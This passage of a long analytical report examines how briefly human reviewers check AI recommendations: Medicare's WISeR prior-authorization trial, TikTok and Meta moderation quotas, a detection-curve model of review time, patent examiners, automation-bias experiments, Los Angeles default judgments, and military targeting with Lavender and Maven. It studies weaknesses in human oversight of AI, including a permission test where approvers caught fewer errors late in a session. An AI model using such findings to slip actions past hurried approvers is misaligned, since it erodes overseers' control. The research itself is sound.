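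Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, is weaker. It prohibits using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, but sets no minimum time for the human part of the decision. An insurer could argue that a one-second signature satisfies it. That argument would be much harder to make in Arizona, but a regulator there would still need evidence of how long the doctors spent, and none of these laws requires insurers to report that time.

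State insurance laws generally do not bind employers that pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal law also overrides many state rules for Medicare Advantage.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, seldom required prior authorization until recently. In January 2026, it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine, to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private companies review the requests with AI and other software.

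The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, states that a licensed clinician must review every denial, but it sets no minimum review time. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives 72 hours as the longest a doctor and patient should wait for an answer to a request made through the companies' online portals.

The companies earn a share of the savings from requests they refuse. They lose the payment if an appeal succeeds, and CMS audits their decisions and cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones. But they still earn money from a wrong denial if nobody appeals it and no audit catches it. The digital-rights group EFF, which obtained internal records by suing CMS, reports that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

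EFF's records show that two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. If clinicians had spent ten minutes on each of the 20,000 denials, the work would have taken about 3,300 hours, or three months for seven full-time reviewers. A proper review of every denial would have been practical, unlike at Cigna, but this doesn't show that the companies carried one out.

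The most visible problem was delay. One request went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS told the New Jersey contractor in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, said before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request in the meantime. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes how doctors and patients also complained of errors. Two contractors attributed their problems to the rushed start, and one of them, Zyter, said that its clinical reviews were unaffected.

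A study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that, compared with other states, use of steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the first six months and use of other targeted services by about 20 percent (summarised in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*). The study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The fall could have come from thorough review that stopped wasteful treatment or from delays that made doctors give up.

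## Review times in content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. In two recent accounts, moderators describe targets that leave them about 20 seconds per item. That is more than Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, and many posts are easier to judge than a medical file. But software now makes most removals on some of the largest platforms without human review, so these times apply to a shrinking and probably more difficult share of decisions.

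### How a post reaches a moderator

When someone uploads a post, software first compares it with databases of known forbidden material and blocks any match. Other posts usually go online within seconds, according to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom based partly on discussions with Facebook, YouTube and four other services. A moderator typically sees a post only if an AI classifier flags it or someone reports it. The post often stays visible until the moderator decides, though some services show it to fewer people in the meantime.

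Moderators rarely review a flagged post immediately, so algorithms rank the queue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. Meta's software also decides some user reports without human review, so reporting a post does not guarantee that a person will look at it.

In 2018, Ellen Silver, then Facebook's vice-president of operations, described in *Hard Questions* how the company handles reports. It sends each report to a team with the right language or training, whose members judge the posts in their queues one by one, sometimes with the surrounding comments for context. Auditors check a sample of the decisions every week. On most services, users can appeal if a moderator removes their post.

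Hard cases can go through several people. In 2023, Meta's systems flagged a video of a Pakistani politician's speech 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Policy experts then decided to leave it up, and the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, agreed.

Platforms often call review time "handling time". According to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, it usually covers one decision by one reviewer, though some platforms add escalations and quality checks. Response time is the time from a report to a decision. The post usually spends most of that time in a queue, so a six-hour response time could include only a few seconds of review.

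Platforms also track the action rate, the share of reviewed posts that they remove or restrict. They often want it high, because that suggests moderators are not wasting time on harmless posts. For posts that software flagged, however, a high action rate means a low override rate, which is as ambiguous here as in other fields.

### Targets of about 20 seconds

Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student at the University of Queensland and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, interviewed moderators in India who judged posts from several other parts of the world. *Judgement call* (University of Queensland, 2025) reports that they routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, which Chatterjee says left 15 to 20 seconds for each. Without breaks, the average would be about 19 seconds. These times are calculated from the workload and shift length, not measured from individual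 reviews.

Using screen sharing, Chatterjee watched moderators pick the posts they could judge quickly and leave the complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also relied on tools that remove flagged words, because this was faster than deciding for themselves. The time pressure affected which posts they reviewed, how closely they looked and what penalty they chose.

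Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, interviewed eleven TikTok moderators and other safety staff in London. The moderators' target was at first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds each. They had to watch every video to the end, mostly at double speed, so a 42-second video would leave no time for a decision. They had a minute to consult the guidelines, but using all of it would take up the time allotted to almost three other videos.

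TikTok also expected more than 90 percent accuracy, as judged by its quality analysts. One moderator said people who scored below 90 percent three times in a row went on a performance plan that could end in dismissal. Someone who judged 1,000 videos a day could meet the target and still get almost a hundred wrong. These workers were anonymous and a union supported the research, but their figure is close to Chatterjee's.

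Other moderators may have more time. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, cites earlier research in which a typical moderator reviewed hundreds of items a day. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a New York University report, put the number of people moderating Facebook and Instagram at 15,000. Users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook alone. Working eight hours a day, five days a week, the moderators would have had about 100 seconds per item. This is a rough average, because software decided some cases and the moderators also reviewed Instagram posts. Barrett recommended doubling the number of moderators to give them more time for difficult decisions.

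### What Facebook said about quotas

Silver called it a misconception that quotas pressured Facebook's reviewers into hasty decisions. Silver wrote that reviewers did not have to judge a set number of posts, because they could recognise nudity within seconds but might need much longer to confirm that someone was impersonating another person. The company had guidelines for how long each type of post might take, but used them to plan staffing and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

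Chatterjee's and Gebrekidan's findings do not directly contradict Silver's account, because he was describing one company in 2018. Head office and the reviewers may also have experienced the same guidelines differently. Barrett found that outside contractors employed the overwhelming majority of Facebook's moderators, and a contractor could easily turn a planning estimate into a target. Cigna and its doctors had a similar disagreement about handle times.

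### Removing the human step

Platforms have mostly handled rising volume by automating decisions. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025, and its automated systems dealt with 93.8 percent of the violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. In the first half of 2026, the automated share was 94.1 percent of about 104 million removals.

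The 112 million removals include comments, which TikTok had not counted before in these reports, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The rise from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025, the figure in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), therefore overstates a year's growth in removals. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its August 2026 report, according to Social Media Today. Over the same period, its EU users grew from 150 million, the figure in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024), to 189 million, so users per moderator more than doubled.

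The number of removals alone did not force TikTok to automate. At 20 seconds each, 112 million removals would take about 620,000 hours, or half a year's work for about 620 people, and TikTok had almost six times that many moderators. But moderators also have to review the posts they decide to leave online, which may be far more numerous. Checking every removal by hand would also keep harmful posts visible for longer.

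The cuts continued in 2026. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at TikTok and Meta affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. The companies were turning to AI but also moving some of the work elsewhere, so AI did not replace every lost job. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) described how dismissed TikTok workers were fighting back.

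Meta has similar plans. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that Meta said in June that AI did half of its content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, describes the aim as automating more than 90 percent of the review work for specific formats by the end of the year. That might not replace 90 percent of the staff, because the remaining work could be the slowest to review. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that the cuts will hurt most in places where Meta's moderation was already weak and where online abuse has led to violence before.

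Automation also undermines Silver's argument that many decisions take only seconds. Suppose that 90 of every 100 posts need 5 seconds each and the other 10 need three minutes each, for an average of 22.5 seconds. If software takes over 80 of the easy posts, the remaining 20 need an average of 92.5 seconds. A 20-second target, which was almost adequate before, would then be far too short. Meta says its reviewers now concentrate on severe, viral and nuanced posts, so they probably need more time per post than they used to.

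### How often people and machines are wrong

TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. If that rate applies to all the automatic removals, about 2.5 million were mistakes. For the first half of the year, TikTok had reported 99.2 percent accuracy for its moderation systems. The software may have got worse, or TikTok may have measured accuracy differently because a standard EU reporting format took effect in July 2025. The 97.6 percent figure leaves out harmful posts that the software never flagged.

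The best-known error rate for human moderators is much higher. Barrett quotes a 2018 paper in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded that moderators made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. Barrett calculated that this would mean 300,000 mistakes a day if people reviewed all three million flagged items. These figures don't show that people make four times as many mistakes as software, because Facebook's moderators got many of the posts that software couldn't settle, and they worked under different rules on a different platform, seven years earlier.

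Appeals don't settle the comparison either. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide between October and December 2025, 87 percent of them automatically, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. Reinstatements equal 4.8 percent of removals, but the figures don't separate human from automated decisions. TSPA points out that a low reversal rate can mean either that decisions are good or that users have given up appealing. Some reinstatements don't correct mistakes, such as when the owner of a hacked account gets it back.

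A fair comparison of people and software would test both on the same random sample of posts. The EU does not seem to require such a test. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the error rates of automated systems among the things platforms must publish. The largest platforms must also describe their moderators' qualifications and languages. The list does not include human error rates or review times.

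### Reversible decisions and injured moderators

Fast decisions are easier to defend in content moderation than in military targeting, because a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake. However, a post about a protest is worth little if it is restored after the protest is over. Missing dangerous content can also have permanent consequences. One of the London moderators remembered a video of someone who had shot himself during a livestream. A moderator who overlooks a warning sign in such a broadcast may not get another chance to intervene.

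Slow review also does harm. Ofcom explains that if a service leaves reported posts up until a moderator sees them, it removes fewer harmless posts by mistake, but more people see the harmful ones. Hiring more moderators shortens the wait but costs money, and Ofcom notes that services may think each extra moderator would prevent less harm if the review queue already puts the worst posts first.

The work can also harm moderators, which complicates any proposal for more human review. Gebrekidan's interviewees said that about 30 of the 1,000 videos they saw each day could be graphic. They described burnout, lasting memories of child abuse and killings, and a gradual loss of feeling. TikTok offered wellness sessions, but attending them lowered the moderators' scores, so many felt unable to go.

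One moderator automatically compared each violent video with worse ones and thought the earlier ones were less bad. Someone who does this may start to apply the rules more leniently, even with plenty of time for each video. Reviewing every post for longer would expose more people to this material, or the same people for longer. Automatic removal spares moderators from watching the videos that software can recognise.

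### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, does not require a person to approve a removal. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025) confirms that the law allows automated moderation and sets no specific rules on the resources platforms must devote to it. Platforms must still apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately.

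Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave it up or show it to fewer people. Platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means, according to the text on Hannes Snellman's website.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the Digital Services Act does not require staff to read every complaint. They point out that its explanatory text calls for human review of complaint-handling "systems", not of each complaint. They argue that overloaded moderators would mostly rubber-stamp the software's decisions, so a smaller, well-paid team should instead study representative samples and correct the system. They would keep proper human review for the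 most serious penalties, such as closing an account.

Griffin and Stallman's reading is plausible, but Article 20 can also be read differently. It applies both conditions to the decisions on complaints, which suggests that a person should contribute something to each decision. Griffin and Stallman also rely on volume, noting that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. If users complained about 1 percent of those removals and each complaint got five minutes, reviewing them would take about 1,900 full-time staff. That would be expensive but possible for Google, which had about 10,000 people moderating YouTube and its other products in 2020.

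Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no minimum review time. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

### Whether removal deadlines speed up review

A legal deadline for removing a post limits response time, not review time. Besides the usual ways of handling too many cases, a platform can meet the deadline by moving urgent posts to the front of the queue. In the first half of 2025, TikTok cut its median response time to orders from EU authorities from six hours to three, despite receiving many more orders. It could have done this by shortening the queue, without any reviewer working faster.

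India has gone much further. In February 2026 it cut the deadline for platforms to remove content at the authorities' request from 36 hours to three, according to Hairsine's *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) reports that a few months earlier India had formalised a portal through which many agencies and state governments can send removal notices. The government therefore made notices easier to send and then gave platforms less time to answer each one.

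The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, predicted that the new deadlines would "eliminate any meaningful human review" and push platforms towards automatic over-removal, The Mainstream reports. Three hours is 540 times as long as a 20-second review, so a reviewer who gets a notice immediately could still examine it carefully. The deadline becomes a problem when hundreds of notices arrive together, or when one arrives at night and needs a translator and a lawyer. If the platform also risks more by removing a post late than by removing it wrongly, its safest course is to remove whatever the authorities ask for without examining it.

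## How the time spent on a case affects the errors a reviewer catches

People who work faster usually make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A reviewer who spends longer on one recommendation is more likely to find its errors, but has less time for the next. The loss of accuracy from hurrying varies a great deal. Patent examiners with fewer hours grant more doubtful patents, but law students with an AI assistant were both faster and more accurate than students without one.

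### A simple detection curve

Suppose that a reviewer who has not yet found the error in a case has the same chance of finding it in every further second. The share of errors the reviewer catches after t seconds is then

d(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where d is the catch rate in Naito's formula and τ is the time a reviewer needs to catch 63 percent of the errors. (Romanchuk and Bondar use the same letter for something else.) A reviewer who takes twice as long catches 86 percent, and one who takes three times as long catches 95 percent.

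The table applies the curve to 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, with τ set at 60 seconds.

| Review time per case | Total reviewer time | Errors caught | Errors missed | Errors caught per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 seconds | 33 hours | 43 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 60 seconds | 17 hours | 32 | 18 | 1.9 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 14 | 36 | 2.6 |
| 1.2 seconds | 20 minutes | 1 | 49 | 3.0 |

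These numbers are only illustrative, because the true τ for claims doctors or content moderators is unknown and would differ from one kind of case to another. The last column shows why fast review can look efficient. The reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds per case catches the most errors per hour, even though they miss 49 of the 50 errors.

The curve also implies that skimming every case can catch more errors than reading a few carefully. In 5.6 hours, a reviewer can spend 20 seconds on each of 1,000 cases and catch 14 errors, or spend two minutes on each of a random sixth of them and catch only 7. Skimming catches more because the first seconds on a case are the most productive. This assumes that the reviewer starts looking for errors immediately. If it takes 15 seconds to open the file and find the right page, skimming catches 4 errors and the careful sample still catches about 7. With the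 same delay, a reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on each case would catch none.

Another assumption is that a reviewer with enough time would find every error, but the voice check on Lavender's names could not reveal some mistakes. Multiplying d(t) by the share of errors that the available evidence could reveal accounts for such mistakes.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The strongest evidence from real work comes from the US Patent Office. Like people who review AI recommendations, its examiners need a reason to say no. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state grounds for rejecting it has to grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of nineteen hours on an application, which includes reading it, searching earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writing up their objections and answering the applicant's arguments.

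Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used a patent office rule that cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent with each promotion. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 and 23.4 hours at grade 14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

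The study covers more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. It compares each examiner's decisions at one grade with the same person's decisions at another, so the comparison isn't biased if the people who reach the top grades were always more generous. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not be getting better inventions.

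Examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. At grade 14, an examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than at grade 7, or 10.3 points higher after controlling for years of experience. The overall grant rate was 68 percent.

Frakes and Wasserman also found signs that examiners were searching less. In the patents they granted, the share of cited prior art that came from the examiner instead of the applicant averaged about 55 percent overall and fell by 5.1 points between grades 7 and 14. With controls for experience, it fell by only 2.0 points. The share of all rejections based on obviousness also fell, by about 5 points. Showing that an invention is obvious takes especially long because the examiner may have to piece together several earlier documents.

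To check whether the extra patents were good ones, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44 percent of the U.S. patents had also succeeded in both places. The patents that examiners granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have done so than those they granted at grade 7.

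They estimate that if every examiner had the hours of a grade-7 examiner, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. Examiners would then turn down about 46 percent of applications instead of 32 percent. If people who review AI recommendations behave similarly, giving them more time could raise their override rate by almost half without any change in the AI.

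Promotion changes more than examiners' hours. Examiners also gain experience, but experience alone can't easily explain why the grant rate within each grade tended to jump after the promotion and then decline over the following years. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more decisions without a supervisor. However, the grant rate also rose after earlier promotions, which didn't change the formal rules on supervision, although supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight. Laziness would have given examiners no particular reason to cut back most on obviousness.

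Success abroad is a rough measure of whether a patent is valid, and the study records the hours the office allowed, not the hours examiners worked. Those hours are also much longer than review times in insurance or content moderation, so a fall from 45 hours to 23 can't show what happens when review time falls from four minutes to four seconds. It does show that even reviewers with many hours per case may not have enough time.

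### AI advice under time pressure

Experiments can vary review time directly, usually with simpler tasks and volunteers who have little at stake. Several concern anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited people online to predict students' performance, showing them an AI prediction from the start. The researchers varied the time allowed and measured how often people agreed with the AI. People with more time were more likely to move away from a wrong prediction. In a second experiment, the researchers set the time for each case according to the AI's confidence. When people could also see this confidence, they became better at rejecting wrong predictions that the AI was unsure about. But overall accuracy was roughly the same however the time was divided among cases.

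The effect of extra time also depends on whether reviewers see the AI's answer before giving their own. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's answer. Those with more time were more likely to drop their own answer and accept the AI's. Extra time apparently makes people readier to abandon whichever answer came first. In most approval queues the AI's answer comes first, so more time should make reviewers more independent of it, but this would not hold if reviewers gave their own opinion first.

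In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens using a set of rules. Some participants saw the AI's advice before deciding, some saw it after an initial decision, some got no advice, and some got a mixture. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without a timer to hurry them through each puzzle. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster than the others and over-relied on it more often. Swaroop and colleagues did not see this pattern without the timer.

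According to Mastrianni and colleagues' summary, people under time pressure were about equally accurate with each kind of advice. Seeing the advice first therefore saved time with little loss of average accuracy. That trade-off is reasonable if all mistakes matter equally, but not for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. People who had worked with the timer on kept working in much the same way after it was switched off. If this also happens at work, reviewers may take a while to start reading more carefully after an employer lifts a quota.

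Mastrianni and colleagues ran an experiment with 35 surgeons, doctors and other medical staff from six health systems. The participants had limited time to decide whether injured patients in twelve simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. With an AI summary of the patient's data and a recommendation, they made more correct decisions than with no AI support and took no longer, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. Unlike the participants in the experiment about treating aliens, these were experts doing something close to their usual work, and their results suggest that advice under time pressure does not always make people's decisions worse.

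### Wrong advice and rare errors

Sleep technologists make decisions almost as fast as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. They divide a night's recording of brain waves and other signals into 30-second segments and label each with a sleep stage. In *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025), 16 technologists spent about two seconds per segment. Without advice, they agreed with the group's majority label for 85.4 percent of segments from standard laboratory equipment and 81.5 percent of those from a device that patients put on at home.

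Some sessions included recommendations, a number of which were deliberately wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on the laboratory recordings and by 7.3 points on the home recordings, which most of the technologists had probably never scored before. Correct advice raised accuracy by 5.4 and 6.5 points. Whether the advice appeared to come from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

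This is a fairly mild case of automation bias. Even with wrong advice and two seconds per decision, the technologists still chose the majority label for about three-quarters or more of the segments. They were trained, and everything they needed was on the screen. They had good reason to stay alert, because about a third of the recommendations for laboratory recordings and over two-fifths of those for home recordings disagreed with the majority label.

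In practice, an AI system's errors are often much rarer. Naito points out that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. The best-known evidence is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. They also tended to give up sooner when tools were rare.

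Fleck and Mitroff questioned this in 2007, when they found that the effect largely disappeared if people could correct their last answer. This suggests that some of the misses were slips by people who had got into a rhythm of pressing "no". But later experiments with X-ray images of luggage found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

In the most relevant replication, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. Harder cases can't explain the difference because the images were identical, but the radiologists may also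 have been more careful in a session they knew was a test.

A more accurate AI could therefore lead its reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors, even if fewer errors got through in total. If Wolfe's rates applied to recommendations, reviewers of 1,000 cases would miss 35 of 500 errors when half the recommendations were wrong, and 3 of 10 when 1 percent were. An organisation that tests its reviewers on cases with many errors may overestimate the share they will catch in daily work, where errors are rarer.

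Most experiments also end before people have had time to get used to the AI, whereas a reviewer may use the same system for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how behaviour changes as people keep using it. They propose measuring a "habituation effect" by comparing people who have had the assistance all along with people who are getting it for the first time at the same point. Anthropic's permission test suggests this effect could be large, because the catch rate was much lower late in a session than early in it.

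### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a debt collector sues and the other side does not respond, the collector can ask for a default judgment. Court staff then have to check that the papers meet the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court in Los Angeles review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend an average of about four minutes on each, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The papers for each request run to about 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds per page.

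Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 percent, a serious defect, such as a debt that was too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent, the court should have reduced the amount. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although the audit found serious defects in six. The research assistants who did the audit spent an average of 14.1 minutes applying the guidelines to each case, more than three times as long as the court's staff did.

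One solution is to hire enough staff to spend 14 minutes on every case. Worledge and colleagues tested another, an AI assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passages in the file that support its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave the assistant to some of them. Each student then reviewed twelve cases and had up to ten minutes for each.

Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly, and their average error rate fell from roughly 12 percent to 6 percent. They also spent 25.9 percent less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49.

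The assistant helped most when a student would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. On questions about the date of the last payment and whether the debt was too old, students made 47 percent fewer errors and took 34 percent less time. Checking a highlighted date takes less time than finding it. Students were also faster at checking whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, but they were hardly more accurate.

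The assistant reduces τ in the detection curve. If a reviewer's time per case falls from 60 seconds to 45 but τ falls from 60 to 30, the catch rate rises from 63 to 78 percent. Review time alone therefore can't show how good a review was. A court might gain more by giving its staff better tools than by requiring them to spend longer on each case.

However, much of the improvement was in fewer false alarms, and the evidence on catching real defects is more limited. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. Students with the assistant caught nine of these, and students without it caught eight. The difference was larger in the 18 reviews where the amount was too high, of which students with the assistant caught 17 and students without it caught 11. Students with the assistant did slightly worse on defects in the debtor's address, catching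 12 of 19, compared with 13 for students without it.

Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. They had two and a half times as long as court staff do, and a checklist that the court does not normally use. Reviewers with only four minutes might benefit even more from the highlighted passages, or they might stop looking at the rest of the file.

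### What extra time buys

Extra time helps a reviewer who can use it to search for something, compare documents or reconsider the AI's answer. It does little for someone who recognises the answer at once, or who has no way of working it out.

In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people each identified what was in 50 blurred pictures. They chose from 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle", then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. First answers took about 14 seconds on average and were right a little under half the time. After adjusting for how blurred each picture was and for differences between people, Almog found that initial accuracy was 2.2 points lower for every extra 10 seconds.

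Thinking longer probably did not cause the mistakes. People tend to spend more time on pictures they can't make out, and Almog deliberately chose a task in which extra effort would achieve little. A long time in a review record may therefore mean that the reviewer was careful, or only that the reviewer was stuck.

Almog's main result is that participants followed the AI's advice less often when they expected a researcher to go over their use of it with them on a video call. The half who expected the call gave the right final answer 78.2 percent of the time, against 80.9 percent for the others. The AI was right 85 percent of the time, so many of their refusals to switch to its answer were mistakes. An employer who treats a high override rate as proof of careful review could likewise push people to reject good advice.

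Patent examiners show a similar contrast within one profession. Drug companies usually patent a medicine's active ingredient first, and later apply for "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or capsule form. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, found that after a promotion gave examiners less time per application, the share of their secondary patents also allowed by the European Patent Office fell by about 10 percentage points. They found no such effect for active ingredients. A chemical structure defines an invention precisely, so examiners can search for it quickly and probably already had enough time.

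The drop was larger when the examiner was unlikely to have had access to the European office's search report on the same invention. Someone else's search can therefore replace some of the reviewer's own time, much as the highlighted passages did for the law students. In 2010, the US office gave all its examiners two more hours per application, and the quality of secondary patents, judged by the same European measure, rose. This makes it more likely that the earlier results were due to time rather than to some other effect of promotion.

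Extra review time may catch more errors and still not be worth its cost. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that more thorough patent examination would be wasteful, because only a minority of patents are ever licensed or end up in court. But Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million, according to a review of their work on the legal site Jotwell.

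## Whether approval in seconds amounts to human control

The reported review times for targeting, insurance claims and content moderation are different kinds of figures, so ranking them by length alone would be misleading.

| Task | Reported time | Kind of figure | What a mistake can cost | Whether it can be undone | What the reviewer could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving a name from Lavender | 20 seconds | One Israeli officer's estimate of their usual time | The lives of the target and people nearby | No | Enough to tell the target's sex, such as a voice; officers did not have to open the intelligence behind the name |
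| Signing off a target in Maven | 45 seconds | One US officer's estimate of their top speed | Lives | No | A map that combines satellite, drone and radar data |
| Denying a claim through PXDX | 1.2 seconds | An average from Cigna's internal records | A medical bill, often for a low-cost test | Usually, if someone appeals or corrects the claim | A batch of mismatched claims, which the doctor could sign without opening a file |
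| Judging a post (moderators in India) | 15 to 20 seconds | A daily workload divided by the length of a shift | A harmless post removed, or a harmful one left online | A removal can, though sometimes too late to matter; harm from a post left online often can't | The post itself |

Some comparisons are valid despite these differences. Cigna's busiest doctor had at most ten seconds for each denial, regardless of how Cigna arrived at its figure of 1.2 seconds. The doctor therefore spent less time on a patient's claim than the moderators in India spent on a social media post.

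The American figure of 45 seconds is the fastest pace one officer thought possible, while the Israeli figure of 20 seconds is how long another officer usually took, so the difference doesn't show that American officers are more careful than Israeli ones. Goals for whole teams are even less informative. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes at least ten rounds of experiments with a targeting system since late 2020, but the thousand targets an hour in its headline is a rate a team might achieve, not a measured review time.

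Review seems to have taken about 20 seconds both for a name in Gaza and for a post in India. But the officer known as B. was describing one step in a longer process, whereas a moderator may be the only person who looks at a post. The moderator also has most of the relevant evidence on screen, while B. could approve a name without seeing the intelligence behind it.

### The argument

Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, cite a claim that the speed and scale of AI targeting "may make human judgment impossible or meaningless". A fuller version of the argument, which also covers claims and posts, has four premises:

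1. Reviewers approve recommendations within seconds.
2. In that time they cannot examine the grounds for a recommendation.
3. Nobody examines the grounds at an earlier or later stage.
4. Control over an outcome requires that someone can examine the grounds for it and does so.

If all four are true, no human controls the outcome. If someone else examines the grounds, the person who clicks "approve" still lacks control, but the organisation may have it. The argument also has to apply case by case, because an average review time of a few seconds can include cases that took several minutes.

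### Whether the figures are reliable

Brian Cox, the former US military lawyer who replied to Elliott, gives the best reason to doubt that reviewers approve targets in seconds. He compared relying on unnamed sources to convicting someone on hearsay, when nobody can test whether the witnesses are reliable. The objection is fair for Gaza, since the 20-second figure comes only from B. According to The Conversation, another Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", but that source was also unnamed and gave no review time.

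Cox was objecting to an accusation of widespread war crimes, which needs much stronger evidence than the claim that some people approve things very quickly. Outside the military, the evidence for quick approval doesn't depend on anonymous witnesses. Computer records show that the lawyer Ralph Gulko spent four seconds on Bock's complaint, and the ten-second limit for Cigna's busiest doctor follows from a count of denials. Approval in seconds is therefore well documented in debt collection and insurance and plausible for Lavender, but the only evidence for Maven is an officer's estimate of what was possible.

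### Whether a few seconds can be enough

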